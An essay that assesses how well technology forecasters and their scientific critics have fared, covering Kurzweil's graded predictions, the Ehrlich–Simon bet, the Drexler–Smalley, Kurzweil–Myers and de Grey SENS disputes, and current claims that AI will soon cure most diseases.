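His hardest prediction to judge is that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he argued that it was not what people had expected, because remote staff sometimes tell the cars what to do and the cars won't stop in some places where human drivers would. He was arguably wrong by eight years, though someone who counts remote help as driving might say that truly driverless taxis have not arrived.

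Brooks also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In July 2026 he agreed to count services with remote helpers, because Waymo would still have to grow from about ten cities to fifty in 2027. He relaxed the definition for a prediction that looked likely to come true either way, but keeps the strict definition for the one that would otherwise be wrong. An independent judge would have been better placed to settle both cases, though Brooks is not necessarily being dishonest.

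A scorecard also leaves out whatever its author did not predict. Brooks says he failed to foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, but this does not count against him because he had made no prediction about it. The cumulative total rose from 46 launches at the start of 2018 to 582 eight years later. He also nearly predicted when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but decided that he knew too little about it. That was sensible, but it means his record only shows how well he forecasts questions he chose.

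### Gradings of Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil has also graded his own predictions, and outsiders have graded many of the same ones. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. If the first two groups count as correct, his success rate was 86%.

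In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers rated statements from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false, and a separate group did the same. Others later judged 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results. The last two columns of the table show approximate Brier scores for an imaginary critic who gave every prediction a 10% chance of coming true and an imaginary enthusiast who gave every one 90%. The scores leave out undecided cases and count Kurzweil's partially correct predictions as wrong.

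| Judges | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false | Critic's score | Enthusiast's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% (12% partially correct) | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Second group of volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% | 0.22 | 0.60 |

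The enthusiast easily beats the critic by Kurzweil's own marks for 2009, but clearly loses by the second group's. Judging whether Kurzweil's critics were right about that year therefore requires first deciding whose marks to trust.

The marks differ partly because Kurzweil reads his own words generously. He counts his prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009 as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts this as true by treating cameras and music players as portable computers. Armstrong's volunteers may have been too strict or unaware of some existing products, but they had less reason than Kurzweil to favour one answer.

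Kurzweil also counts predictions that were a few years from coming true as "essentially correct", arguing that his book made predictions for decades rather than single years. Later retellings omit this allowance. For example, AI for Good, a United Nations platform, reports him as saying that 86% of the predictions "were correct to the year".

The number of predictions depends on how the judge divides up the text. Kurzweil once counted 108 predictions for 2009 and later 147, while Armstrong counted 172. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A forecast of no change would also have got the second one right. The same is true of the 2019 prediction that the volunteers rated most accurate,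 which was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

Dividing the text into separate predictions can also exaggerate failures. Many of the false predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality, such as three-dimensional phone calls and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil overestimated how quickly virtual reality would spread, and the volunteers counted that error repeatedly.

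These percentages don't show whether Kurzweil was a good forecaster, because nobody knows how often an ordinary informed person would have been right. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. But when readers asked how he had calculated chance, Armstrong replied that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to have a proper base rate. The blog Cold Takes reviewed predictions by science-fiction writers and also found no clear numerical standard for a good record, so it relied on judgement.

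Kurzweil complains that his critics choose their examples unfairly, and he has a point. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, ignoring most of the other 139. But outsiders who check a whole list can also find very low accuracy. Software engineer Dan Luu checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions and judged only 7% of them accurate, while an admirer had cited the same list as evidence of 86% accuracy.

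Luu also offers some support for the scientists' claim. He argues that Kurzweil predicted computer speeds by extending a curve, although chip engineers knew that the fastest growth was temporary. Among the people Luu examined, those with deep knowledge of a subject, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, predicted it much better than the futurists did. However, he took the futurists from an existing list and chose the accurate predictors from memory. He acknowledges that this could bias the comparison, since people tend to remember the specialists who were right.

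### What a bet can show

To make a bet, both sides must agree on wording, a date and a way to decide the winner. Economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu wrote. He usually waits for somebody to make an extreme claim and then bets against it. He was also lucky at least once. He bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

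Caplan is close to a real example of the habitual doubter, although he chooses his bets carefully. Luu points out that Caplan's method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan relied on a base rate, saying that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver too little. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of his economics exams, and he bet that AI would not do well on his exams by January 2029. Within months, a newer model earned an A on the same exam. A base rate of 95% implies that about one technology in twenty is an exception, but to identify AI as one, Caplan would have needed to know how quickly it was improving.

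The best-known bet about the future was between Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, and the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would soon cause mass famine. Simon thought people would respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980, Simon invited Ehrlich to bet on the prices of raw materials. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two sides notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, had risen by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich's side would pay.

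The world's population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, so the total price had fallen by about 58%. Ehrlich had reasoned from a real obstacle, the Earth's limited supply of each metal, but he gave too little weight to the ways people could get around it. Other specialists have similarly overlooked solutions that nobody had yet found.

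The result is weaker evidence than it seems. Ehrlich specialized in animal populations, not metal markets, so we can infer little from his defeat about how specialists forecast their own subjects. The prices of the five metals also tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, so they were not five separate tests. In 2010, economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most ten-year periods since 1900, so Simon was partly lucky in the starting date. Still, metal prices were only a stand-in for Ehrlich's larger prediction, and the famines he had expected in the 1970s did not occur on anything like the scale he described.

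As in the Austad–Olshansky wager, neither Ehrlich nor Simon had to state a probability, so their bet doesn't measure calibration. The outcome also depended on what they agreed to measure. In 1995, Ehrlich and climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including rising temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare, not the state of the environment. They settled only the bet on metals, which both sides had expected to win.

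## How well-known critiques by scientists turned out

Scientists and futurists have argued for decades about using machines to build things molecule by molecule, reproducing the brain in software, and repairing the damage of ageing. Enough time has passed to check, at least in part, who was right. In each dispute, critics doubted the predicted date and named an obstacle, and some also called the goal impossible or unworthy of serious discussion. These claims have to be judged separately.

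### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's fingers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", devices that would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) describes the world Drexler envisioned, in which assemblers build anything with absolute precision and give people something close to immortality. Drexler gave no date in the letters Baum printed, but Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s.

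Drexler expected each device to carry out about a million steps a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single device that added one atom at each step would need

5 × 10²² ÷ 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 1.6 billion years to make it. The idea therefore requires trillions of devices, which is why Drexler wanted machines that could build more machines.

Richard Smalley, a chemist who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes (cage-like carbon molecules), thought assemblers were physically impossible. He gave his reasons in September 2001 in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Its subtitle includes a prediction of how soon such robots will appear: "The simple answer is never." Smalley assumed that an assembler would need several fingers to control all the atoms near a reaction. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would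 be too fat to fit into a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger would not come off. A scientist interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* had named the same two problems in 1997, but was less sure about dates and said that great examples would seem far away until one morning they were in the newspaper.

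In an open letter in 2003, Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, in which the bonds between neighbouring atoms are enough to hold each atom. He pointed out that enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, have no fingers either. Drexler also quoted Smalley's own remark, similar to Clarke's law, that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong.

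Smalley then changed his objection. He wrote that if assemblers worked like enzymes, they would need water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Without water, he said, Drexler would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". This was an overstatement, because chemists carry out precise reactions in other liquids every day and had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. In a letter the following year, reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but of none willing to endorse the claim about water.

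Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. Molecules have to approach each other along a particular path, with many atoms moving in the right way at once, and enzymes manage this by surrounding the molecules with a large, complicated structure. Smalley suspected that the list of reactions a simple arm could perform reliably would be "a very, very short list". Drexler had answered that designers could choose reactions that do work, and that holding the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted ones.

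How reliable the reactions are matters a great deal, because the errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance of building a part with 10,000 steps and no mistakes is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. If only one step in a million fails, the chance is 99%. Drexler claimed the reliability of a computer's digital switches, on the basis of calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). Neither he nor Smalley could settle the question with an experiment.

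### Thermal motion and the National Research Council

Physicist Richard Jones made a different objection in his book *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of molecules, heat keeps every part shaking, and surfaces that come close together in water tend to cling. Engineers who copy the gears and bearings of large machines have to fight both effects. The shaking is easy to estimate for a part that behaves like a spring of stiffness k. Its typical displacement is

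x = √(k_B T ÷ k)

where k_B T, the thermal energy, is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. With a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre, which is fairly soft, the part wanders by about 0.2 nanometres, more than the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre it wanders by only 0.02 nanometres.

Drexler had made this kind of calculation himself, which is why his designs use stiff, diamond-like parts that work in a vacuum. But a machine built this way would have trouble in the body, where proteins and other molecules would stick to it. Jones's argument is therefore stronger against Kurzweil's nanobots in the capillaries than against a sealed factory. Cells use soft machines that exploit the shaking and stickiness, and Jones thought engineers would do better to imitate them. He said Drexler's route looked much less promising than its supporters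 believed, but did not say that a law of physics forbids it.

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council included one in *A Matter of Size*, its assessment of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee judged that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems Drexler proposed would achieve, how fast they would run or how often errors would occur. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. Its conclusion differed from the views of both Drexler, who thought his calculations were sufficient, and Smalley, who thought the question was closed.

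Researchers have since done some of what Smalley doubted on a small scale, but nobody has built anything like a nanofactory. In 2008 a team led from Osaka University used the tip of a microscope to swap single atoms of silicon and tin on a surface, which showed that an atom that sticks to a tip can also leave it. In 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, as a ribosome does. The machine took about twelve hours to add each amino acid, while a ribosome adds many in a second.

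Kurzweil's prediction for the 2020s is almost certainly wrong, since only three years of the decade remain. Smalley's "fingers" objection applied to a machine that Drexler had not proposed, but his later doubt about the range of reliable reactions still stands. The claim that an assembler will never be built remains unproven, and twenty years without one add little support to it, partly because few people have tried to build one. Drexler complained in 2003 that the belief that the goal was infeasible was slowing American progress. If critics help to discourage funding, a missed date is weaker evidence that the technology is physically impossible.

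Smalley also had a stake in the outcome. According to Baum, he was a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology research effort, and he worried that talk of the field's dangers threatened public support. Specialists who depend on public money have reason both to promise benefits and to deny that their field could produce anything frightening.

### The brain and the genome

In August 2010 news reports said that Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the human brain within a decade. He soon corrected this to two decades, and said he meant understanding its basic principles of operation. To show that the task was manageable, he estimated how much information the brain's design contains:

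1. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, or 6 billion bits, which he rounded to 800 million bytes.
2. Much of this is repetitive, so a computer could compress it to about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of that, 25 million bytes, describes the brain.
4. That is equivalent to about a million lines of computer code.

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked Kurzweil's premise that the genome holds the brain's design. Myers argued that the genome holds a set of molecular tools and the conditions for using them. The brain takes shape as hundreds of billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings, so a programmer who started from the genome would have to simulate the whole of development. Myers's example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's method would reduce to about 12 bytes.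 Biologists learned what RHEB does only by altering one protein and measuring the effect on others, because they could not have worked it out from the sequence.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome. He was using the genome to put a limit on the brain's complexity, as an answer to people who thought a simulation would need trillions of lines of code. This argument is better than Myers allowed, but the limit it gives is incomplete:

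information in a newborn's brain ≤ genome + rules by which cells and molecules behave + information from the womb

Kurzweil counted only the genome and left out the basic rules of chemistry, but those may not take long to write down, so his total might not be far wrong. But a short description can be very hard to find or use. There are 2²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible programs of 25 million bytes, and knowing that one of them would produce a brain doesn't help anyone find it. Running a program that grew a brain molecule by molecule would also require far more computing power than anyone has.

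Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, compared Kurzweil's argument to counting the transistors in a computer chip and concluding that every program written for it must be simple. The comparison fits what people learn during their lives, which comes from outside the genome just as software comes from outside the chip. This is a reason to doubt Kurzweil's hope of copying a particular person's mind. The comparison fits the general plan of a newborn's brain less well, because an embryo receives nothing in the womb that resembles a finished program.

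Kurzweil also argued that the brain's structure is repetitive. He said that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats one module of four neuron types about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Myers agreed about the repetition but said that each pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, is as unique as a snowflake and that the differences matter. Nobody knew how many of those differences a simulation could safely ignore, which was probably the crux of their disagreement.

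Myers complained that Kurzweil gave no reason for choosing his date over one five or fifty years away, because Kurzweil had never measured how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how quickly they were learning. Myers said he did not object to the date itself. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepted Kurzweil's broad account of technological progress but doubted that anyone could apply it to an individual technology, where hurdles and breakthroughs are impossible to predict.

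Myers himself predicted that in 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions. He was right, and nobody can do so today. But he had also listed working out how a protein folds from its sequence as an unsolved first step. In late 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold largely solved that problem with a method from outside biology. It predicted the folded shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Its developers had trained it on known protein shapes, and it did not have to simulate the folding.

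### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft and the founder of a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a more general reply to Kurzweil, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Kurzweil expected the "singularity", when machines would far surpass human intelligence, by 2045. He thought the 21st century would see about 20,000 years of progress at today's rate (quoted in The Dish, *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Allen and Greaves (2011) answered that science does not work this way, because researchers need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system. They called this effect the complexity brake.

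A simple model shows how such a brake could work. Suppose that research capacity doubles every five years, and that each new step in understanding takes twice as much work as the last. Scientists then complete only one step every five years, however large their capacity becomes, which is the linear growth in understanding that Linden described. If each step takes a fixed amount more work than the last, understanding still speeds up, and the number of completed steps eventually doubles about every ten years. The dispute depends on how quickly the work becomes harder, which neither side had measured. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* makes the same criticism of Allen that Myers made of Kurzweil, that slow progress and a long way to go do not show that science will miss a specific date.

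Allen and Greaves considered three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of them to succeed by 2045. They thought duplication would fail because a scan does not reveal how the parts behave, just as a bird's anatomy alone would not be enough to simulate flight (quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*). They thought building AI from scratch would fail because AI research was not speeding up either and the complexity brake also applied to it.

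In his reply, *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), Kurzweil repeated his argument from the genome and added evidence about software. On one standard planning problem, computers had become about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This showed that software can improve very quickly, but only on a problem people already knew how to state exactly. Kurzweil also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that people absorbed in today's difficulties cannot imagine the tools that later generations will have.

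Since 2011, neuroscience has mostly progressed as Allen and Greaves expected. Researchers published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but still have no simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024 an international team published the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Kurzweil's date of about 2030 for understanding the brain's basic principles therefore looks much too early.

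Allen and Greaves had said that software powerful enough to start a singularity would require a deep understanding of cognition. The systems that reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and solved the hardest FrontierMath problems are evidence that people can build capable software without that understanding. These systems use networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons, but their designers did not copy the brain's wiring or first explain how people think. The designers still cannot explain in detail how the trained systems reach their answers.

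Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a forecaster who expects people to fly soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as bird muscles do. An opponent answers that evolution took billions of generations to produce birds, and that there will be endless details to work out. The essay's data on engines suggest that the forecaster was right. This is only one example, chosen in hindsight, but it shows why the complexity of a natural system is weak evidence about how hard it is to do the same job another way.

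AI's progress does not prove Kurzweil right about the singularity, because his deadline is 19 years away and people still disagree about whether today's systems match human intelligence in general. Allen and Greaves said the singularity was a very long way off, not that it was impossible. They were right that neuroscience would advance slowly, but they underestimated the chance that AI would advance without it.

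### De Grey's plan to repair ageing

Aubrey de Grey trained in computer science before he turned to the biology of ageing. He proposed viewing ageing as seven kinds of damage and repairing each kind without first understanding all the processes that cause it. He called the programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS).

| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Loss of cells | Replace them with stem cells |
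| Cancerous growth | Delete the genes that let cells divide without limit |
| Senescent cells, which stop dividing but do not die | Kill them |
| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply cells with energy | Put spare copies of the genes in the cell's nucleus |
| Waste inside cells | Add enzymes from microbes to digest it |
| Waste between cells | Use the immune system to clear it |
| Links that stiffen tissues | Break them with drugs |

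*Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan* (Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues, 2006) quotes de Grey as saying that every repair "should be fully working in mice within just 10 years" and that people might have them all about a decade later. That implies success in mice by about 2016 and in people by about 2026. In *Aubrey de Grey Responds* (2005), he was a little more careful and did not expect the technologies to be available to humans for at least 20 years. He usually added that his timetable depended on funding of about $100 million a year.

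Twenty-eight scientists who study ageing published a statement against the programme in *EMBO Reports* in 2005. They objected that nobody had shown that any of its therapies extended the life of any organism, and they considered it far from plausible that the programme would reverse human ageing within their lifetimes.

Estep and colleagues gave the most detailed technical objection, which was to de Grey's proposal for cancer. Telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, shorten each time a cell divides, which limits how many times it can do so. Most cancers avoid this limit by using telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens telomeres. De Grey wanted to delete the genes needed to lengthen telomeres from a large fraction of the body's cells, which would require several deletions in each of several trillion cells. If a method treated three trillion cells and failed in only one in a million, three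 million cells could still lengthen their telomeres, and a cancer can start from one. Estep and colleagues said that the best available methods fell short of the requirement by many orders of magnitude, even in a laboratory dish.

They also doubted that the treatment would help even if it worked. Mice without telomerase developed more cancers of certain types and died younger once their telomeres had shortened to human length. De Grey partly answered this by proposing to replace the body's stem cells about every ten years with new ones that had long telomeres, but that added a second unproven treatment.

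### The *Technology Review* prize

Jason Pontin, the editor of MIT's magazine *Technology Review*, had trouble finding a working specialist in ageing who would refute de Grey in detail. According to Bionity's *De Grey Technology Review controversy*, he announced a $20,000 prize in July 2005 for any molecular biologist with publications in the field who could prove that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and a foundation de Grey had co-founded each pledged half. Live Science reported that five teams entered and three met the terms.

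The five judges did not award the prize. They included the geneticist Craig Venter and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who later published the scorecard of his own predictions. The judges thought the entry by Estep and colleagues was the best of the three but did not consider SENS "demonstrably wrong". *SENS survives Pontin's challenge* (2006) quotes them as writing that most radical ideas are wrong, but that one occasionally turns out to be true. In comments that appear in Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, de Grey took the verdict as a sign that his colleagues had been unwise to speak out so strongly.

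The verdict gave SENS less support than de Grey implied, because the entrants had to prove that nobody should discuss the plan, which is much harder than showing that it will probably fail. Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, also objected that none of the judges was an expert on ageing and that they had failed to check whether de Grey represented published evidence accurately. For example, de Grey had cited a mouse study as evidence that a type of change in gene activity slows with age. Estep replied that in normal mice this change had increased at every age measured. A specialist could check that claim quickly, but the panel of distinguished outsiders had not addressed it.

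But Estep and colleagues also claimed too much. They called any claim of a cure for ageing pseudoscience if it came before evidence that the treatment worked or a scientifically supported explanation of ageing. By that standard, proposing a specific repair and asking for money to test it could count as pseudoscience until the test succeeds. Their objection is stronger against de Grey's dates. One of their warning signs is predicting when an untested therapy will arrive despite being unable to predict how long a routine experiment will take.

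### The evidence on ageing in 2025 and 2026

The dates De Grey predicted have passed or are passing. Nobody has all seven repairs working in mice, and no treatment has reversed ageing in people. His projects received only a small fraction of the money he asked for, so his timetable was never tested under the conditions he described. Experts who predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow have been more accurate than he has.

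The removal of senescent cells is the part of the programme that has held up best. In 2016, researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that it extended the median lifespan of mice engineered so that a drug would kill these cells by about a quarter. *Cellular Senescence*, a 2021 review, notes that many scientists dismiss SENS as science fiction but calls treatments aimed at senescent cells one of the most promising approaches to longevity. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, a 2025 essay, lists removing these cells among the methods that have extended animals' lives. The 2005 statement was correct that no repair had yet extended an animal's life, but one did within eleven years.

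Results in people have been much weaker. In 2020 a drug meant to kill senescent cells did no better than a placebo against knee arthritis. Lecanemab, an antibody that clears a kind of waste from between brain cells, won full US approval for Alzheimer's disease in 2023, but in its main trial it slowed patients' decline by about 27% over 18 months and did not stop it. *Antiaging Strategies and Remedies*, a 2024 review, says that most research against ageing is still done in non-human systems.

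Deleting telomerase genes would require editing nearly every cell in an adult's body, which also remains impossible. Estep and colleagues did not expect gene-editing tools to become several orders of magnitude better "any time soon—if ever". CRISPR, introduced six years later, made gene editing far easier but did not solve this problem. In 2023, de Grey's newer foundation began a large study that gave some mice a gene for telomerase, the enzyme he had once proposed to remove.

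The claim that SENS was unworthy of learned debate has held up worst. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging*, a scholarly comparison from 2025, treats it as one of two prominent frameworks for dealing with the complexity of ageing. The other, published by mainstream researchers in 2013, lists the main biological processes behind age-related decline. De Grey did not necessarily cause the progress on senescent cells. His critics had said from the beginning that SENS combined other people's sound research with his own speculation. The sound research might have gone ahead without him.

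### Dates, obstacles and impossibility compared

| Dispute | Forecast date | Obstacle | Claim of impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | 2020s: almost certainly too early | Fingers: irrelevant to Drexler's design. Controlling reactions: still unsolved | "Never": unproven |
| Brain simulation and the singularity | About 2030 for the brain's principles: probably too early. 2045 for the singularity: open | Complexity of the brain: real, but much less of an obstacle to AI | None made |
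| Repair of ageing | Mice by 2016: missed. Humans by 2026: almost certainly missed | Deleting genes in trillions of cells: still unsolved | "Unworthy of learned debate": too strong |

The critics were right more often about dates than about mechanisms. But they hardly needed their scientific training to doubt these dates, since someone who habitually doubts forecasts would have done just as well.

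The scientists' success at identifying obstacles is more impressive, because someone who knew no biology could not have explained why a genome is not a blueprint or why deleting telomerase might cause cancer. They were least reliable when they drew conclusions about a goal from an obstacle to one way of reaching it. Smalley did this in his argument about fingers and again in his argument about water, and Allen and Greaves did it in their argument about brain science. Jones avoided the mistake by criticising one route and recommending another.

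These cases are not a fair sample of critiques by scientists. They became famous because the forecasts were so bold, and bold forecasts usually fail, which makes anyone who doubted them look perceptive. The disputes also lasted because the technologies did not arrive. If assemblers had appeared in 2005, Smalley's article would now be cited as a failed prediction, like Newcomb's essay on flying machines. The cases also don't cleanly divide scientists from futurists, since Allen, a critic, was a businessman, and Drexler, the futurist in his dispute, had a doctorate in molecular nanotechnology from MIT. A fairer test would take every technology forecast that scientists disputed in a leading journal during, say, the 1990s, including the modest and forgotten ones, and score each objection separately on its date, its obstacle and any claim of impossibility.

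## The dispute over whether AI will soon cure most diseases

The boldest current forecasts about medicine come from heads of AI companies who know a good deal of science. The deadlines for these forecasts have not yet passed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and later did research at Stanford, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold. Their critics include chemists and clinical researchers who have spent decades developing drugs. Both sides know that experiments are slow and that most drugs fail, but they disagree about which step holds medicine back, and therefore about how much AI can speed up progress.

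### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. He defined powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. The likely results he listed include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's disease, a possible fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of 150 years, the age Austad has bet on.

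Amodei named five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Scientists often lack good data.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow people down.
- Physical laws are absolute.

An air force that has run out of planes, he wrote, gains little by hiring more pilots.

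Amodei expects rapid progress anyway, because he thinks that major discoveries, made about once a year, together drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of these are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that more intelligence could produce them at least ten times as fast. He notes that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that small, poorly funded projects often succeed. Many also come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool.

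The CRISPR example is less clear than Amodei suggests. Before anyone could edit genes with it, researchers had to show that it protects bacteria from viruses, which they did in 2007, and then work out how it cuts DNA. Cleverer people might have thought of these experiments sooner, but they would still have had to do them.

His figures for cancer also fall short of his forecast. Amodei says that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. After a century at that pace, the share of today's rate that remained would be

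0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

which is a fall of 87%. A fall of 95% would take about 148 years. Compressing a century into a decade would therefore not be enough unless AI also improved on the trend.

Others have accepted much of Amodei's list but weighed it differently. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expected slower progress than Amodei did because he saw institutions and laws as a greater constraint. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, put more emphasis on slow experiments and poor measuring tools. Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei was too cautious. They argued that AI would become far smarter than any human and find ways around the limits, for example by building robots to run experiments faster.

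### Hassabis's decade

Hassabis made his best-known forecast on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025. When the interviewer asked about the end of disease, he replied, "I think that's within reach," and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." Fanatical Futurist (2025) also quotes him as saying, more tentatively, that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases".

In his later statements, he gave no date for this. Two days after the broadcast, he wrote in a post that AI could "perhaps one day even solve all disease" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, 2025). At Google's developer conference in May 2026, he again spoke of "one day solving all disease" (Song, 2026). Only the statement with a date can turn out to be wrong, and even that one gives no probability, so someone who thought the chance was 20% could honestly have made it.

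The goal is also ambiguous, because a disease can persist after a cure exists. A reader discussing a reply to Hassabis pointed out that tuberculosis, the deadliest infectious disease, already has a treatment. It still kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries.

Hassabis based his optimism on faster drug design. He told CBS News that designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. But ten years and billions of dollars is close to what it takes to develop a drug, including human trials and failed drugs, and designing the molecule is a much smaller part of that work.

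### Where drugs fail

Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who blogs for the journal *Science*, wrote the reply that the reader was discussing. He published it within days of the interview as *The End of Disease* (2025). Lowe has long argued that finding a molecule that acts on its target is seldom the hardest part of making a drug. Drugs usually fail because the target turns out not to matter much in patients, or because the drug harms them in unforeseen ways.

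The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, and its partners published success rates for drugs in human trials from 2011 to 2020. Only about 8% won approval, which took 10.5 years on average. The table adds an assumed five years for laboratory work and shows what would happen if AI or reform improved one part of the process.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
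|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 8 |
| Laboratory work takes one month | 10.6 | 8 |
| Twice as many drugs succeed in mid-stage trials | 15.5 | 16 |
| Trials and review take half as long | 10.3 | 8 |
| All three | 5.3 | 16 |

Even if AI did the laboratory work almost instantly, a drug started today would typically reach patients in 2037. Amodei answers that AI could run many projects at once. Ten times as many equally good candidates would eventually produce ten times as many approvals, but only if ten times as many patients volunteered and someone funded the trials.

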